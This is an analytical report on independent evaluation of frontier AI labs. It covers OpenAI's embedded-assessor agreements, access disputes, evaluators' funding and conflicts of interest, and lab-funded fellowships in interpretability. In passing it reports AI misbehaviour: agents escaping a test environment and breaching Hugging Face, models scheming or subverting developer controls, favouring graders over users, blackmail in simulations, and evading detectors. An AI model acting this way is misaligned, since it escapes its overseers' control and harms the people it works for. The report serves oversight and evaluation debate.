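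Nanda was less convinced by experiments that suppressed words connected with being tested and measured how the model's behaviour changed. Suppressing a word inside the model can also stop the model from writing it. A model that doesn't write "this is a test" may behave differently for that reason alone, whatever it had represented internally. Banning the words from the output while leaving the activations alone would help separate these explanations. Nanda can't run that comparison on Claude, though Anthropic could do so in an afternoon.

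### The agreements at OpenAI

Embedded assessors could run such an experiment if their agreement allowed it. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to host independent evaluators with the same access as its employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match this, according to AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi.

Researchers soon proposed how the promise should work in practice. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published on 21 September, recommended continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every three months, and a clear way to escalate problems. Its contributors included several of the people behind the three access levels. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that the programme might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies ignored their findings.

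On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with four organisations. The terms below come from the participants' announcements, including passages that Mowshowitz quotes, and from Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

| Assessor | Subject | Access | Size of the first phase | Publication |
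|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developer's controls, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, records of flagged behaviour, approved staff | Six people for four months | Two reports; OpenAI can ask to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A few models with their raw reasoning, selected tests, transcripts, safety documents | Six weeks from early December | One report; OpenAI can ask to redact non-public information, and results on internal-only models stay private |
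| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints to sample from, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | One training run, with a second assessment under discussion | Findings after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Goodfire | Faults that appear during training | Models' internals, analysed with Goodfire's software | Interpretability researchers embedded at OpenAI | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

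Goodfire is the only one of the four whose stated job is to study model internals. The published terms for the others mention transcripts, checkpoints and written reasoning, but not activations. Transluce can use some of its own tools on the models it receives, which might allow some interpretability work. Apollo will examine whether reasoning about subversion would be detectable, and could do much of that work by reading the model's written reasoning.

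This arrangement is an odd way to check a company's interpretability evidence, because the group best equipped to do so reports mainly to the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes OpenAI's researchers as the "primary audience" for Goodfire's work. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work, though he is glad OpenAI is getting the help. Goodfire may well make the models safer by finding faults early, but readers of a system card would still need someone to tell them whether the card's claims about the model's internals are correct.

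Outside evaluators' right to publish has improved since June. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol that month through an API, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. Under the new agreement, Apollo can explain how OpenAI's redactions affect its conclusions. It can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

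*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes Transluce's terms in more detail. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers computing costs and provides the devices and desks. OpenAI must approve each team member and decides on any request for further access. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. It will also give an unredacted report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee can act on findings the public never sees, but it is part of the organisation under assessment.

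### The argument over "employee-like access"

Altman had promised access like an employee's, but Transluce says its access is "not comparable." Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance.

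Access to staff and messages matters even to an assessor who mainly wants to check experiments. A system card might report only one of the 20 steering experiments a team tried. The assessor could confirm that result by rerunning the experiment, but would learn about the other 19 only from conversations and internal records.

Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, compares the terms with METR's October proposal. METR wrote that independent researchers would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR's first assessment is narrower than the survey of misalignment METR had proposed. Mowshowitz adds that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its safety rules.

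Some of the strongest criticism comes from three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired. One of them, Tomek Korbak, called Altman's public promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. Another, Mikita Balesni, said that in his last week he had watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and had asked colleagues why they had to do so after Altman's promise.

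Korbak, Wang and Balesni argue in their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that their dismissal has made former colleagues afraid to work openly with outside experts. Mowshowitz says the stated grounds involved improper sharing of information during an outside safety collaboration. The three say they acted within the company's working norms at the time. They have an obvious grievance, but their concern doesn't depend on who is right about the firings, because an employee who isn't sure what is allowed will probably tell an assessor less.

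OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list, and have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside assessors, described the access as "deep" and said it focused on the tools and models most important for assessing safety claims.

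That is a reasonable defence of a pilot, and OpenAI and Transluce plan a follow-up of about eight weeks with broader access in early 2027. But this defence doesn't explain why Altman promised more in September. The reports on refused requests should help show whether the limits mattered in practice.

### Six days on the Hugging Face breach

The new agreements are still far more generous than the terms of the inquiry into the Hugging Face breach. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts many open models. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside inquiry, in which three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices answering seven questions agreed in advance. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

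Mother Jones reports that two of the three came from METR and the third from another safety nonprofit. OpenAI first gave them two days on site, then invited them back twice. They had so much material to read that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the three later said the agents' reports were often wrong, overconfident or missing important details.

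Three people working for six days put in 18 person-days. Apollo's team of six could put in about 500 over four months if everyone works full time. That should leave time to check an AI agent's summary against the original transcripts and to follow up on something unexpected.

The investigators also couldn't query the main model involved in the breach. They could read what the agents had written and done, but they couldn't change a prompt to see whether the behaviour went away. Patching or steering a model requires running it, so they couldn't use interpretability to understand that model. An explanation the developer based on the model's activations would have been just as hard for them to check.

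### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic moved faster than OpenAI but chose a less obvious partner. In mid-September it announced that the consulting firm Accenture would provide embedded evaluators who would have employee-like access, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Accenture has a separate arrangement to promote Anthropic's tools to businesses. The companies' press releases didn't address the possible conflict of interest, and Anthropic didn't respond to NPR's questions.

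Anthropic offered broad access to Accenture, which has a commercial reason to please it, while OpenAI offered narrower access to specialists at Transluce. Neither arrangement is ideal for checking interpretability evidence. Accenture's evaluators may be allowed to examine Claude's activations, but they would need people who can design a patching experiment and recognise a misleading result. Their reports will be easier to trust if Anthropic lets them publish the terms of their access and the requests it refused, as OpenAI has agreed to let Transluce do.

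Google signed the White House accord of 29 September, in which AI companies promised to work with an independent auditor or evaluator on their safety practices, but there doesn't seem to be a public agreement that places outside assessors inside the company. Nanda wrote that the Jacobian lens was worth replicating on Gemini. A replication would show whether the method works on a second family of frontier models, which an experiment on Qwen can't, but readers would still depend on a developer's account of its own model.

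The companies have most of the bargaining power in these arrangements, as Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR. For instance, the biology evaluator SecureBio agreed to five working days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release and got four. The voluntary standard SecureBio follows suggests that 20 or more working days are often necessary. Kokotajlo wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

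### What it would take to check one number

Suppose a developer reports in a future system card that, in 6.5% of its responses, a model suspected it was being tested without saying so. Different checks would test different parts of that claim.

| Question | Repeating the method on an open model | Expert review of the report | Embedded assessor with access to activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the method detect hidden suspicion in any model? | Yes, if researchers train a model to have it | No | Yes |
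| Could something simpler explain the reading? | Sometimes | A reviewer can suggest an explanation but not test it | Yes, with freedom to run new experiments |
| Is 6.5% correct for this model? | No | No | Yes |
| Did the company leave out less favourable readings? | No | Rarely | Only with internal records or candid staff |

An assessor who only reruns the company's code would catch arithmetic errors but could repeat errors in the method. If a tool meant to detect suspicion also responds to fiction, every rerun will mislabel the same stories. The assessor needs to write new prompts, including ordinary conversations and obvious fiction, and measure how often the tool raises a false alarm. This requires permission to choose the experiment as well as to see the activations.

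Nobody has a perfect record of when a model represents its situation as a test. Anthropic's researchers have compared the Jacobian lens with natural language autoencoders as detectors of this test awareness, and Nanda considers their agreement moderate evidence for both. But the two methods rely on how the model represents words, so they could share a mistake. Steering is a partly separate test, because a researcher can predict how the model's behaviour should change before running the test.

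Outside groups could do much of the preparation without access to the closed model. They can measure false alarms on open models trained to hide a suspicion, then publish the prompts, the threshold and the expected result before anyone runs the test on a closed model. An embedded assessor would then need only a short time with the activations, and the company would have less room to choose the most flattering analysis afterwards. The assessor's agreement with the company would also have to allow publication of the result. Under its current terms, Transluce couldn't publish the result for a model that OpenAI uses only internally.

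## Startups and nonprofits between the labs and the universities

OpenAI chose four organisations as embedded assessors, none of them a frontier lab or a university. Three evaluate AI models, and the fourth, Goodfire, sells interpretability software. These organisations can pay engineers to maintain a tool for years, while a university group often loses its best programmer when a student graduates. They can also work with several developers, whereas a lab's own researchers can look inside only that lab's models. Apollo Research's *About Apollo* mentions evaluations for all the major labs in 2025.

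Some also have the engineering to work with very large models. In February 2026, Goodfire described collecting activations from a trillion-parameter model, which wouldn't fit on NDIF's largest server.

Developers won't share confidential material with just anyone, so these organisations also invest in security. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* links to its announcement of a SOC 2 Type II certification, which follows an outside audit of how a company protects its customers' data. Apollo Research is working towards the same certification, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It puts every new project at its highest level of secrecy until someone makes the case for lowering it. This secrecy makes sense for a company with access to OpenAI's unreleased models, but an academic who studies Pythia can publish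 everything by default.

### Goodfire

Goodfire is the clearest test of whether interpretability can be a business. Eric Ho and Dan Balsam, who had worked together at a recruiting startup, founded it with Tom McGrath, who had started DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that also commits itself to a public purpose. Anthropic is one too, so this legal status alone is weak evidence of independence.

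| Round | Amount | Led by | Other investors include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed, August 2024 | $7 million | Lightspeed Venture Partners | Menlo Ventures, Juniper Ventures, South Park Commons |
| Series A, April 2025 | $50 million | Menlo Ventures | Lightspeed, Anthropic, B Capital |
| Series B, February 2026 | $150 million, at a valuation of $1.25 billion | B Capital | Juniper, Menlo, Lightspeed, Salesforce Ventures, Eric Schmidt |

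Anthropic invested only $1 million, or 2% of the Series A, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, which relays reporting by The Information. That stake is unlikely to give it much influence over what Goodfire publishes. Anthropic's endorsement may have been worth more to Goodfire than the money. In Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*, Dario Amodei called mechanistic interpretability "among the best bets" for making neural networks understandable. PYMNTS named Anthropic in its headline, *Anthropic-Backed Goodfire Raises $50 Million to Access AI’s ‘Internal Thoughts’*.

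IT之家 says that OpenAI approached Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while OpenAI was investigating its own safety incidents, and that Sam Altman joined some of the discussions. A senior OpenAI manager reportedly suggested buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, over four times its February valuation. Goodfire's managers thought the company could be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several developers. The account comes from unnamed sources.

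Goodfire works on language models and on scientific models, with partners such as Microsoft, the Mayo Clinic and the Arc Institute, which built the DNA model Evo 2. In its best-known language-model result, Goodfire used signals from inside a model as part of the reward during reinforcement learning, and reports that this halved hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. A model rewarded for satisfying a detector may learn to evade the detector instead of making fewer false statements, so any assessment of the result should measure hallucinations with a test that played no part in the training.

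Goodfire examined a model that the company Prima Mente had built to interpret epigenetic data (chemical changes that affect how genes work), and says it found a new class of biomarkers for detecting Alzheimer's disease. In a funding announcement, Goodfire called this the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model. That is a large claim for a company to make about its own work, but other scientists can test a proposed biomarker on new patients without access to the model, so this result is easier to check than most claims about Claude's internals.

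Goodfire publishes a good deal for a startup. It has released dictionaries for Llama and DeepSeek-R1, and its 2026 research includes detecting evaluation awareness from a model's output scores. But only its own researchers and customers can use its platform. According to Pulse Augur's listing of an MIT Technology Review article, its product Silico lets engineers look inside a model and adjust it during training. Goodfire has promised to publish only some of what it finds at OpenAI. Readers of its papers may never find out if its tools often fail on customers' models.

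### Apollo Research

Apollo Research moved from interpretability towards work that developers and other companies were ready to pay for. When it launched in 2023, it had eight researchers and engineers and was looking for another $1.4 million to get through its first year. Rethink Priorities, an established nonprofit, was its fiscal sponsor and gave it a legal home. Some Apollo staff had worked on the paper by Casper and colleagues, and when Apollo introduced the paper in April 2024, it called interpretability-based evaluation "a core part" of its vision. It wanted to establish both what a model did and why.

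Apollo Research's *18-month update* (2024) still described interpretability as one of the organisation's two kinds of technical research. Apollo's *Scheming research* lists one example, attribution-based parameter decomposition. Unlike sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into parts, this method breaks up the weights and looks for the simplest description of the mechanisms in them.

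By 2026 Apollo Research's priorities had changed. Its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) describes research on scheming (when a model secretly pursues goals its developer didn't intend), evaluations with frontier developers, and a team that builds monitors for coding agents. That team's product, Watcher, helps companies catch agents that leak passwords or exceed their instructions.

In January 2026 Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was changing from a nonprofit to a public benefit corporation, because it didn't think a nonprofit could meet the growing demand for its evaluations and research. The investment firm 50Y led its first funding round, and Juniper Ventures, which has also backed Goodfire, took part. Philanthropic funding still pays for some of the governance work and research. The new company bought the nonprofit's intellectual property at a price set by an outside valuer, so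 investors didn't get donor-funded work for free.

Apollo attributes its change of legal form to demand. Lack of access may have contributed to its change in research, since an organisation can't sell evaluations based on activations it isn't allowed to see. Apollo still asks for that access, but for now it has stronger commercial reasons to hire people who monitor agents than people who trace circuits.

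### The nonprofits

Transluce, which has remained a nonprofit, researches AI systems that help people oversee other AI systems, investigates incidents, and makes Docent, a tool for analysing what agents have done. It says it wants to make its tools open and accessible. It can do that work without a developer's permission, but it needs permission for the OpenAI assessment.

METR does little interpretability, but it shows how much money an evaluator can raise without charging AI developers. CNBC (2026) reports that METR received about $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with $13.6 million in total contributions in 2024. It has fewer than 50 full-time staff.

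EleutherAI, Decode Research and FAR AI rely less on confidential access. EleutherAI's Pythia models came with a training recipe that the Peking University group could repeat. Decode Research runs Neuronpedia, where anyone can browse Google's dictionaries or try Anthropic's Jacobian lens on an open model. FAR AI helped organise the sandbagging game with UK AISI and Anthropic. These projects suggest that intermediaries pass methods between labs and universities quite well. They are much less able to share findings about closed models, because the agreements that give them access also restrict what they can publish.

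### Depending on the companies they assess

An intermediary may want a lab's money, and an evaluator always needs access to its models. The lab can withdraw either, and the organisations deal with this risk in different ways.

| Organisation | Legal form | What it accepts from developers | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfire | Public benefit corporation | Investment from Anthropic, access to OpenAI's models | Sells to several developers |
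| Apollo Research | Public benefit corporation | Market-rate fees for evaluations | No payment that depends on the result, no investment from companies it evaluates |
| Transluce | Nonprofit | Computing, devices and desks at OpenAI, but no payment for the pilot | Publishes its working conditions and the requests OpenAI refused |
| METR | Nonprofit | Free computing and access to unreleased models | No other payment from AI companies or their employees |

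Apollo Research argues that evaluators should earn a fair fee, as in established industries. Financial auditors, for example, charge the companies they audit. Apollo bars staff with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it, and it refuses grants and investments from companies it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Under Apollo's rule on investments, Goodfire couldn't evaluate Claude, because Anthropic has invested in Goodfire.

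The new company plans to have two "mission directors" on its board, who are independent of Apollo and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. Daniel Kokotajlo holds one of these seats, and the other will exist only when the board grows from three members to six. His criticism of the labs' bargaining power makes him a credible choice, but the other two current directors can outvote him.

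Refusing fees reduces the pressure on METR, but METR said in a disclosure quoted by NPR that its work with unreleased models and its free use of AI products still give it a reason to keep a "cordial relationship" with the companies. This conflict of interest is probably the hardest to remove, because any nonprofit, startup or professor that publishes a harsh report may not get access to the next model.

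Transluce relies mainly on disclosure. It will describe its working conditions at OpenAI using AEF-1, a standard from the industry group AI Evaluator Forum. The standard covers working conditions and conflicts of interest, and several evaluators have adopted it. Conrad Stosz, Transluce's head of governance, also chairs the forum, so he represents both an evaluator and the group that sets its disclosure rules. Readers can use disclosures to judge when to discount a report, but disclosure can't give the evaluator more time or access.

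Critics don't think these safeguards go far enough. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that in a truly independent investigation, OpenAI wouldn't set different terms for each assessor or have the final say on much of what they examine. It calls Goodfire's terms the vaguest, because "deep access" could mean almost anything. Thezvi mentions the rejected purchase and invites readers to judge Goodfire's motives for themselves.

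The rejected purchase could support either side. Goodfire turned down more than $5 billion to keep selling to several developers, which shows that it values its independence, at least commercially. Other labs would hesitate to give Goodfire access to their models if they thought it worked for OpenAI. But its business also depends on discretion, since few labs would hire a firm that publicised the faults it found at another lab. OpenAI could also make another offer, which gives Goodfire's shareholders a reason to stay on good terms with it.

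Apollo has a different problem at OpenAI, because the two organisations have done research together. Their earlier projects include tests of OpenAI's training against scheming, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo will now assess whether OpenAI's training encourages models to subvert their developer's controls, so it could end up judging methods it helped to test. Yet one joint study found that models could increasingly favour what they thought their grader wanted over users' instructions as reinforcement learning progressed. This is some evidence that a close relationship doesn't always keep unflattering results from becoming public.

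An evaluator that also sells a monitoring product benefits when customers believe that agents are dangerous. This incentive is less familiar than the incentive to go easy on clients. If Apollo reports that a model schemes, its evidence deserves as much scrutiny as it would if Apollo had found nothing.

### Who should pay

In autumn 2026 the companies' promises to embed outsiders made it urgent to settle how those outsiders would be paid. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need financial independence and a viable business model. He asked whether an auditor's business would "dry up" after an unfavourable report. Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy nonprofit Fathom, worried that evaluators who depend on labs for revenue would start approving whatever they were shown.

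Anthropic is paying for its first embedded evaluators, who come from Faculty, Accenture's AI business. It defended this by saying the need was urgent, and said the money should come from "pooled or government sources" in the long term. It was also talking to METR and other nonprofits that planned to try out parts of the arrangement with their own funding.

The salaries involved are small by the industry's standards. Apollo's team of six at OpenAI adds up to two person-years over four months. If each person-year costs $500,000, which is only an assumption, the staff cost is

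$$6 \times \tfrac{4}{12} \times \$500{,}000 = \$1 \text{ million}.$$

METR's new funding commitments would cover about 70 such projects, but METR needs the money for its own work. The shortage of qualified people may be a more serious limit. Kevin Werbach of the University of Pennsylvania told CNBC that the evaluation field is "not robust enough right now".

Computing is harder to make independent. As long as the weights stay on the developer's machines, an assessor has to use those machines, as Transluce will at OpenAI. A common fund could repay the developer, but the developer would still control how much computing the assessor gets.

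A pooled fund would also need to choose the evaluators itself. If every frontier lab paid a fixed share and an independent board assigned the work, an evaluator could write a harsh report on one lab without losing its next contract. If each lab could still choose its own evaluator and have the fund pay, evaluators would still have a reason to avoid harsh reports.

Freedman proposes that the government license "independent verification organisations", which would test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, includes the idea, and Fathom helped draft some of the bill's language. California's governor has signed two related bills, one creating a framework for these organisations and the other creating a register of AI auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI supported both.

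Licensing could exclude evaluators who approve everything, but it wouldn't determine who pays the honest ones. It would support interpretability only if the safety criteria required evidence from a model's internals. If behavioural tests were enough to pass, licensed evaluators would have little reason to employ anyone who can run a patching experiment.

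## How labs' money and mentoring shape outside research

Unlike embedded evaluators, academics and independent researchers don't usually have contracts with the labs, but labs can still influence their work through fellowships, grants, free use of models, joint projects and jobs. For example, Anthropic provided the money, mentors and method when two of its fellows wrote circuit-tracer, a free program for mapping circuits in open models.

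### Pay, computing and selection

Anthropic planned its fellowship as a six-month pilot for 10–15 people. It now lasts four months and has had more than 200 fellows since early 2025. Applicants don't need a doctorate or published papers. According to the posting for the mid-2026 cohorts, Anthropic selects fellows through reference checks, technical tests, interviews and a research discussion. Fellows must already have permission to work in the US, UK or Canada.

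The nonprofit MATS runs a fellowship with mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and organisations outside the labs. About 2,200 people applied for about 120 places in summer 2026, according to MATS's analysis of that round. MATS used a language model to screen out applicants who clearly fell short and to score the rest. About 600 people then applied to particular mentors, who ranked the ones they wanted. So although MATS is independent of the labs, a lab employee who mentors there has a lot of say over who gets in.

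| | Anthropic Fellows | MATS, winter 2027 | OpenAI Safety Fellowship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Four months | 12 weeks, with a possible extension of 6–12 months | Almost five months |
| Pay | $3,850 a week | $6,400 a month, plus housing and meals | Monthly stipend, amount not in the announcement |
| Computing | About $15,000 a month | Up to $16,000 a month on technical tracks | Computing support and credits for OpenAI's models |
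| Where projects come from | Mentors pitch ideas, and fellows choose and shape them | Fellows usually agree a project with their mentor | Fellows work with mentors, and OpenAI lists priority areas |

Anthropic pays about $16,700 a month, more than two and a half times the MATS stipend, though MATS fellows don't pay for housing or meals. MATS has quickly raised its computing budget, from $12,000 for the whole programme in *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* to as much as $48,000 over three months in its winter call.

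An Anthropic fellow gets about $60,000 of computing in total. At $12.29 per H100-hour, the price assumed in the proposal for small analogs, that buys about 4,900 hours. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training a cross-layer transcoder on Gemma 2 9B takes 3,844 hours, so a fellow could afford to train one, with only about 1,000 hours left to correct mistakes.

Free use of a lab's commercial models is much less helpful for mechanistic interpretability. OpenAI (2026) gives its fellows credits but no access to internal systems, so they can prompt its models but can't patch their activations. Its list of priority areas doesn't mention interpretability, though the list isn't meant to be complete. Credits cost a lab little and make black-box research cheaper, which may draw some people away from studying internals.

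The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI announced the fellowship hours after The New Yorker reported that the company had dissolved two of its safety teams. OpenAI had probably started planning the programme before that report, since it includes mentors and office space, although the timing looks bad. A better objection is that a five-month fellowship without internal access can't replace a permanent team that has it.

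### Following one project

Circuit-tracer is an example of how these arrangements work. Projects have to fit Anthropic's research priorities, and this one followed directly from earlier work by the fellows' mentors, Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey. Anthropic now credits its fellows with introducing "a new method", which is too generous, because Ameisen, Lindsey and their colleagues had already published the method. The fellows added a public version that works on open models.

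Anthropic says in its fellowship posting that fellows mainly use open models and public interfaces, so a fellowship doesn't normally include access to Claude's activations. But fellows regularly talk with people who study Claude's internals, an opportunity that a university group working on Gemma usually lacks.

The programme aims for public results. In the pilot, Anthropic wanted every fellow to finish as first or joint first author of a paper. It did not formally employ the fellows, and the postings don't explain who owns the code or ideas they produce. That makes little difference for circuit-tracer, which anyone can use and modify, but it could matter to a fellow who invents something a company wants to sell.

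Anthropic says that over 35% of past fellows have gone on to join it full-time. It said in an earlier posting that over 40% had received offers, but some people decline offers, so the two figures don't show that hiring has slowed. Anthropic also used to say that over 80% of fellows in previous cohorts had produced papers, and now says that over 65% of fellows have published. Recent fellows may not have published yet.

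A job on the interpretability team also provides the access to Claude's internals that the fellowship lacks. For someone who wants to run patching experiments on Claude, getting hired by Anthropic is a much clearer route than any public programme for outside researchers. When the lab hires someone who already knows its methods, the university or nonprofit where that person might have worked loses a researcher who could have scrutinised the lab's work.

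### How advice spreads

Lab researchers also influence people they don't pay. In his advice to newcomers, last updated in September 2025, Neel Nanda recommends specific exercises, software and open models. The software includes TransformerLens, which he created. He admits that he often links to his own work because he knows it best. He also suggests newcomers try to copy a mentor's taste in research, and invites them to apply to work with him through MATS.

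That December Nanda added links to his team's new, more pragmatic approach. A newcomer could learn the basics from his exercises, choose a problem from his team's list and apply to have him as a mentor. This might save the newcomer months on a dead end, but it also gives one person's judgement a lot of weight in a small field.

His team at Google DeepMind wanted that kind of influence, and called on researchers in industry and academia to adopt its approach. It also thought the field was investing too much in sparse autoencoders. But it didn't call for an end to ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models, and it credited academics with helping it reach its conclusions.

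It is hard to tell how many people followed Google's advice. Some may have lost interest in sparse autoencoders because of the evidence rather than the advice, such as Kantamneni and Engels' finding that they offered no consistent advantage for probes. But the team contributed to that evidence too, since Nanda and his colleague Senthooran Rajamanoharan co-wrote the study. In 2026 university groups were still testing sparse autoencoders, and Alibaba released a large new set.

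### Public and philanthropic money

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) funds interpretability with fewer conditions on what researchers study. NSF announced $9 million for Northeastern University to build NDIF, the shared service for experiments on large open models. It has released the money gradually. HigherGov, which tracks government contracts and grants, lists an initial $1.6 million that had grown to $6.2 million. Researchers who use NDIF can choose their own questions but are limited to the models it can run.

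Even public computing programmes may rely partly on companies. Granted's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026) reports that NSF has committed $35 million over five years to the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers computing power and data. The programme's pilot combined government supercomputers with cloud credits from industry.

Labs contribute to Britain's main fund for this kind of work, the Alignment Project. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the project raised £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Anthropic was one of the original backers. The project received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals.

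OpenAI's share is about a fifth of the total, enough to raise concerns about influence. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says the company's money doesn't affect the selection process and only lets the fund support more projects that reviewers have already vetted. This is fairly convincing for the first round, because the process was well under way when OpenAI joined. It would be less convincing in a later round, when the organisers would know which companies they hoped would contribute again. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reports that the advisory board also includes Zico Kolter, a member of OpenAI's board, though an adviser doesn't necessarily choose the winners.

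The fund doesn't appear to copy a lab's agenda when it chooses projects. The 60 projects include work in economics, mathematics and cognitive science, and none of the three that UK AISI highlights is mainly about reverse-engineering a model. Applicants could get ideas from the labs, since UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* points them to lists by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research, but it also welcomes proposals that don't match its own list.

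OpenAI seems to want outsiders to do different work from the labs. It says that labs are uniquely placed to do research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing, but have no comparative advantage in many other kinds of research. It hopes independent teams will explore conceptual and theoretical ideas that may not fit any one company's plans, which would widen the range of research. OpenAI also assumes that outsiders can't examine frontier models, though that is partly its own decision.

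Public money can be unreliable too. In February 2026 UK AISI expected to open another funding round that summer. Its *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, although other academic grants should follow. A research group can't hire a doctoral student for four years if the money depends on a round that may not happen.

Philanthropic funders have much more money, and some of them choose topics quite narrowly. In 2026, Schmidt Sciences, a foundation set up by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, invited proposals for an interpretability pilot with grants of $300,000 to $1 million. Tel Aviv University's *Request for Proposals* lists the pilot's three directions as detecting deceptive behaviour, steering models to be more truthful, and applying those methods. A separate programme on trustworthy AI offers up to $5 million per project, but Schmidt Sciences ties it to its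 own research agenda. Someone who wants to study how models represent grammar would struggle to fit into the pilot, even though no lab is running it.

The largest philanthropic funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, whose figures are often best guesses, puts Coefficient's spending on AI safety at $400 million in 2025 and $1 billion in 2026. These totals cover policy and many other subjects, and the bulletin doesn't give a separate figure for interpretability.

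Anthropic's fellowship is small by comparison. At current rates, four months of pay and computing come to about $127,000 per fellow, so 200 fellows would cost about $25 million, not counting benefits or mentors' time. Earlier fellows had different terms, so the real total will differ. If labs have an outsized influence on young researchers, it probably comes more from their mentors and jobs than from their spending.

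This could change as more philanthropic money comes from the labs' success. The bulletin forecasts that the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, will give $250 million for AI safety in 2026, after giving nothing in 2025. Only Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy would give more. One of OpenAI's co-founders runs the relevant team, so a grant from the foundation won't give researchers much independence from the labs.

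### Does mentoring narrow the field?

Defenders of mentoring can point out that new researchers are bad at choosing problems. A mentor at a lab knows which failures appear in current models and which methods have already disappointed the staff, sometimes from results the lab never published. Without that advice, a student might spend a year improving a method that a mentor could have warned her about.

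When MATS surveyed alumni in late 2025, 32 people said the programme had helped by improving their research or technical skills, the most common answer. Thirty named a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. The analysis's conclusion that connections and credentials matter most is true if the last three answers are combined. But the 123 respondents chose to take part, and alumni who did well were probably more likely to reply.

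Mentors may pass on their priorities along with their skills. According to MATS's *Summer 2026*, each group of fellows works around a shared research agenda, and mentors choose applicants partly by how well they would fit. Fellows who hope for a job or a reference have a reason to pick a question their mentor likes, so other questions can become less common even if nobody forbids them.

This worry seems more justified for the choice of topics than for the suppression of bad news. Anthropic's fellows tested 16 models from several labs in simulated companies and published the finding that models resorted to harmful behaviour, including blackmail. Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, whom Nanda was mentoring, reported that some of Anthropic's results on the Jacobian lens didn't replicate on Qwen. But the first result embarrassed the whole industry, and the second concerned a competitor of Nanda's employer.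 A better test would be how often fellows publish results that mainly embarrass their own mentor's company.

There is also little information about where people end up. MATS says that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 work in AI alignment, transparency and security, but this figure combines jobs at labs, universities and nonprofits. In its 2024 survey, three early alumni said they were working on AI capabilities, and two of them mentioned pretraining at Anthropic. Three people are too few to show that the programme mainly supplies people to build models. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an analysis of more than 600 alumni profiles, still lists which fellowships lead to which labs as an open question.

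There is even less information about topics. No public count seems to compare the topics of interpretability papers by lab-mentored researchers with those of papers by similar people who had no lab mentor. Even if a count showed a difference, the reason might only be that people who already liked a lab's agenda applied to work with it.

MATS could get around this problem with records it already has. In summer 2026 it scored applicants to its main technical track, with half the weight on research skills, and the highest scorers went on to choose mentors. Applicants just above and just below the cutoff should be very similar, but only the first group had a chance of a place. Let $T$ be the average share of a group's later papers on topics that labs list as priorities, and $O$ the share of the group that received an offer. The effect of an offer is then roughly

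$$\text{effect} = \frac{T_{\text{above}} - T_{\text{below}}}{O_{\text{above}} - O_{\text{below}}}$$

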